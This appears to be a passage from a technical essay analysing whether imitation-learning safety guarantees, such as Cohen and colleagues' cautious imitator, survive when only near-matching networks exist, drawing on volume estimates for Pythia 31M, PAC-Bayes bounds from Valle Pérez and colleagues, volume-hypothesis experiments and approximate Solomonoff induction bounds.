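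The estimator is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of 1,000. Subtracting 10 bits from the logarithm of the estimate therefore gives a lower bound on the volume with 99.9% confidence. The imitation theorems need a lower bound, and this one comes from measurement, without any assumption about simplicity. It relies on accurate distance measurements.

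For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats (0.0144 bits) of the trained one is about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. Storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each would take only about 1 billion bits, so either the estimate still misses much of the volume or the trained weights lie in a very unlikely part of the initial distribution.

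Even 1.2 billion bits might be tolerable for plain prediction. If Pythia itself were the demonstrator and its inputs came from the data used for the estimate, the volume and the tolerance would each account for 0.0144 bits per prediction after 83 billion predictions. For the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues, however, α would have to be below 2^(−1.2 billion).

A low average divergence on a dataset also doesn't guarantee a low divergence when the inputs change. The measurement has to start from a trained network. If the demonstrator is a person, the programmers can measure the volume around a network that fits her recorded choices, but they can't tell from this how closely the network would match her in other situations.

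### The total weight of everything that fits

For a deterministic demonstrator, we can set the tolerance to zero and require a match only on the training inputs. The near-matches are then all the parameter settings that fit the training set S. Their share of weight space, P(S), is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. The target function is one of them, so P(S) is at least as large as the target's prior weight and may be far larger.

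Valle Pérez and colleagues use P(S) in a PAC-Bayes bound. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Such a bound limits, with high probability over the choice of training examples, the average error of functions drawn from the learner's updated distribution. It depends on the KL divergence from that distribution to the prior. For a learner that discards every function that fails to fit and keeps the others in proportion to their prior weights, this divergence is ln(1/P(S)). With m training examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

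−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

This formula doesn't require knowing the target's prior weight or complexity. But P(S) isn't available until the labels are, so the formula can't guarantee in advance that the learner will do well.

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images, each labelled by whether it belonged to one of the first five of ten classes. The table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. The last column gives the value of P(S) implied by the bound, assuming δ is 0.05. Under a uniform prior, log2(1/P(S)) would be 10,000 bits.

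| Images | Actual error | PAC-Bayes bound | Implied log2(1/P(S)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | about 2,060 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | about 2,760 bits |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 32.0% | 48.5% | about 9,550 bits |

The prior gives the correct labels vastly more probability than coin tosses would for digits and clothing, but only slightly more for photographs. The error bound for a fully connected network on the photographs was 51.8%, which is no guarantee. When Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the actual error.

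Random sampling can't estimate a probability as small as 2^(−2,060), so these values of P(S) rely on two approximations. The first treats the network as infinitely wide, and its estimates matched direct sampling very well on sets of ten images. The second simplifies the resulting calculation, and it seemed to overestimate probabilities in a test on the seven-input network. If it also overestimates P(S) here, the bound is too low.

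The assumptions about the data matter more for imitation. Training and test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and the network must be able to fit every training set that can occur. Applying the bound to ordinary training also assumes that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit. An imitator violates independence as soon as its own choices lead to situations the demonstrator would rarely encounter. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell (2010) for tasks that restart after T steps. If a classifier errs at a rate of ε in the situations that the demonstrator encounters, an imitator using it has an error of at most T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this bound is 100 errors, or one for every step.

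*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* examines whether most of the weight in P(S) belongs to functions that generalize. According to the volume hypothesis, it does, and this is the main reason gradient descent finds good networks. Earlier tests conflicted. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until one fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, and found that typical networks that fitted the data often did about as well as trained ones or better.

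The 2026 experiments with two-valued weights cover part of the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images, two datasets, and three networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. They use the Wang-Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm becomes less likely to move to combinations it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the estimates show how common each one is. One run took 645 hours.

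Between 30 and 300 images, the advantage of gradient training over a typical fitting network shrank in all twelve comparisons. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four, by about one percentage point or less in three of them and by 4.3 points in the other. At 600 images, training was still ahead in every comparison, by 5 to 14 percentage points. These results support the paper's conclusion that the advantage depends on the amount of data, but the experiments stop well before the point where the advantage would disappear, if it does.

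The experiments measure volumes directly and never estimate a function's complexity, so they don't depend on the step from a simple target to a large prior weight, which the paper takes only when discussing earlier work. But they can't supply the missing prior weight. The algorithm determines volumes only relative to one another, within a restricted range of accuracies, so the total P(S) remains unknown. And a large share of the volume for functions with 75% test accuracy doesn't establish the weight of the one function that gets every image right.

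### Near matches in an imitation guarantee

Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the learner's list contains only a policy close to the demonstrator's, but part of their argument extends to that case. Suppose the list includes a policy ν with prior weight w(ν) that stays within ε bits of the demonstrator's log-probability for every action and history. In the proof of Theorem 2, the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight does not rise on average when the demonstrator acts. For ν, the inverse can rise by a factor of up to 2^ε on average. Over n demonstrated actions, the chance that ν ever drops out of the top set is therefore at most

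2^(nε)·α/w(ν).

While ν remains in the top set, the imitator is at most 2^ε times as likely as the demonstrator to choose an action without a query. A tolerance ε of 0.001 bits allows an increase of 0.07% per action. These increases multiply, so a particular run of 1,000 unassisted actions could be twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and a run of 10,000 about 1,000 times as likely. A guarantee over a long period needs a tolerance well below one bit divided by the number of actions, which makes near matches rarer.

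The weight w(ν) also belongs to a single policy, whereas the tolerance volume belongs to a group of policies. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters with 256 possible values each, and 500 of them must have particular values to match the demonstrator. The near matches have a combined prior weight of 2^(−4,000), but each individual setting of the parameters has a weight of 2^(−80,000). If the programmers could merge settings with almost identical behaviour into one policy, they could use the combined weight. They would have to find those groups first, and α would still have to be below 2^(−4,000). The query bound effectively grows with the fourth power of the inverse weight, so it would contain a factor of about 2^(16,000).

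A plain Bayesian learner would lose only 4,000 bits on the same network, plus the tolerance, but this assumes that it computes the mixture exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a trained predictor that only approximates the mixture, with a KL divergence from the mixture to the predictor of at most η bits. For a demonstrator with prior weight w, they bound the total squared error of the predicted probabilities by a constant close to 1.1 times

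log2(1/w) + η/w.

With w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.001, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,050. Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor. For example, a history could have a probability of 2^(−20) under the mixture but be certain under the demonstrator. If a predictor replaced its first 1,048 predictions after that history with coin tosses, its average loss on training data drawn from the mixture would rise by at most 0.001 bits, but all 1,048 coin tosses would occur on the demonstrator's data. If we treat the near matches in the 500-weight example as one policy, with a weight of 2^(−4,000), the same training error would allow a practically unlimited number of bad predictions.

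When demonstrators are drawn from the prior, the approximation increases the average error only by an amount proportional to η. Li and Teng also cover demonstrators drawn from another distribution, provided that it never gives a policy more than C times its prior weight. The error is then at most proportional to log C + Cη. The argument from typical demonstrators relied on the same condition on the distribution, and for a single known demonstrator C is again 1/w.
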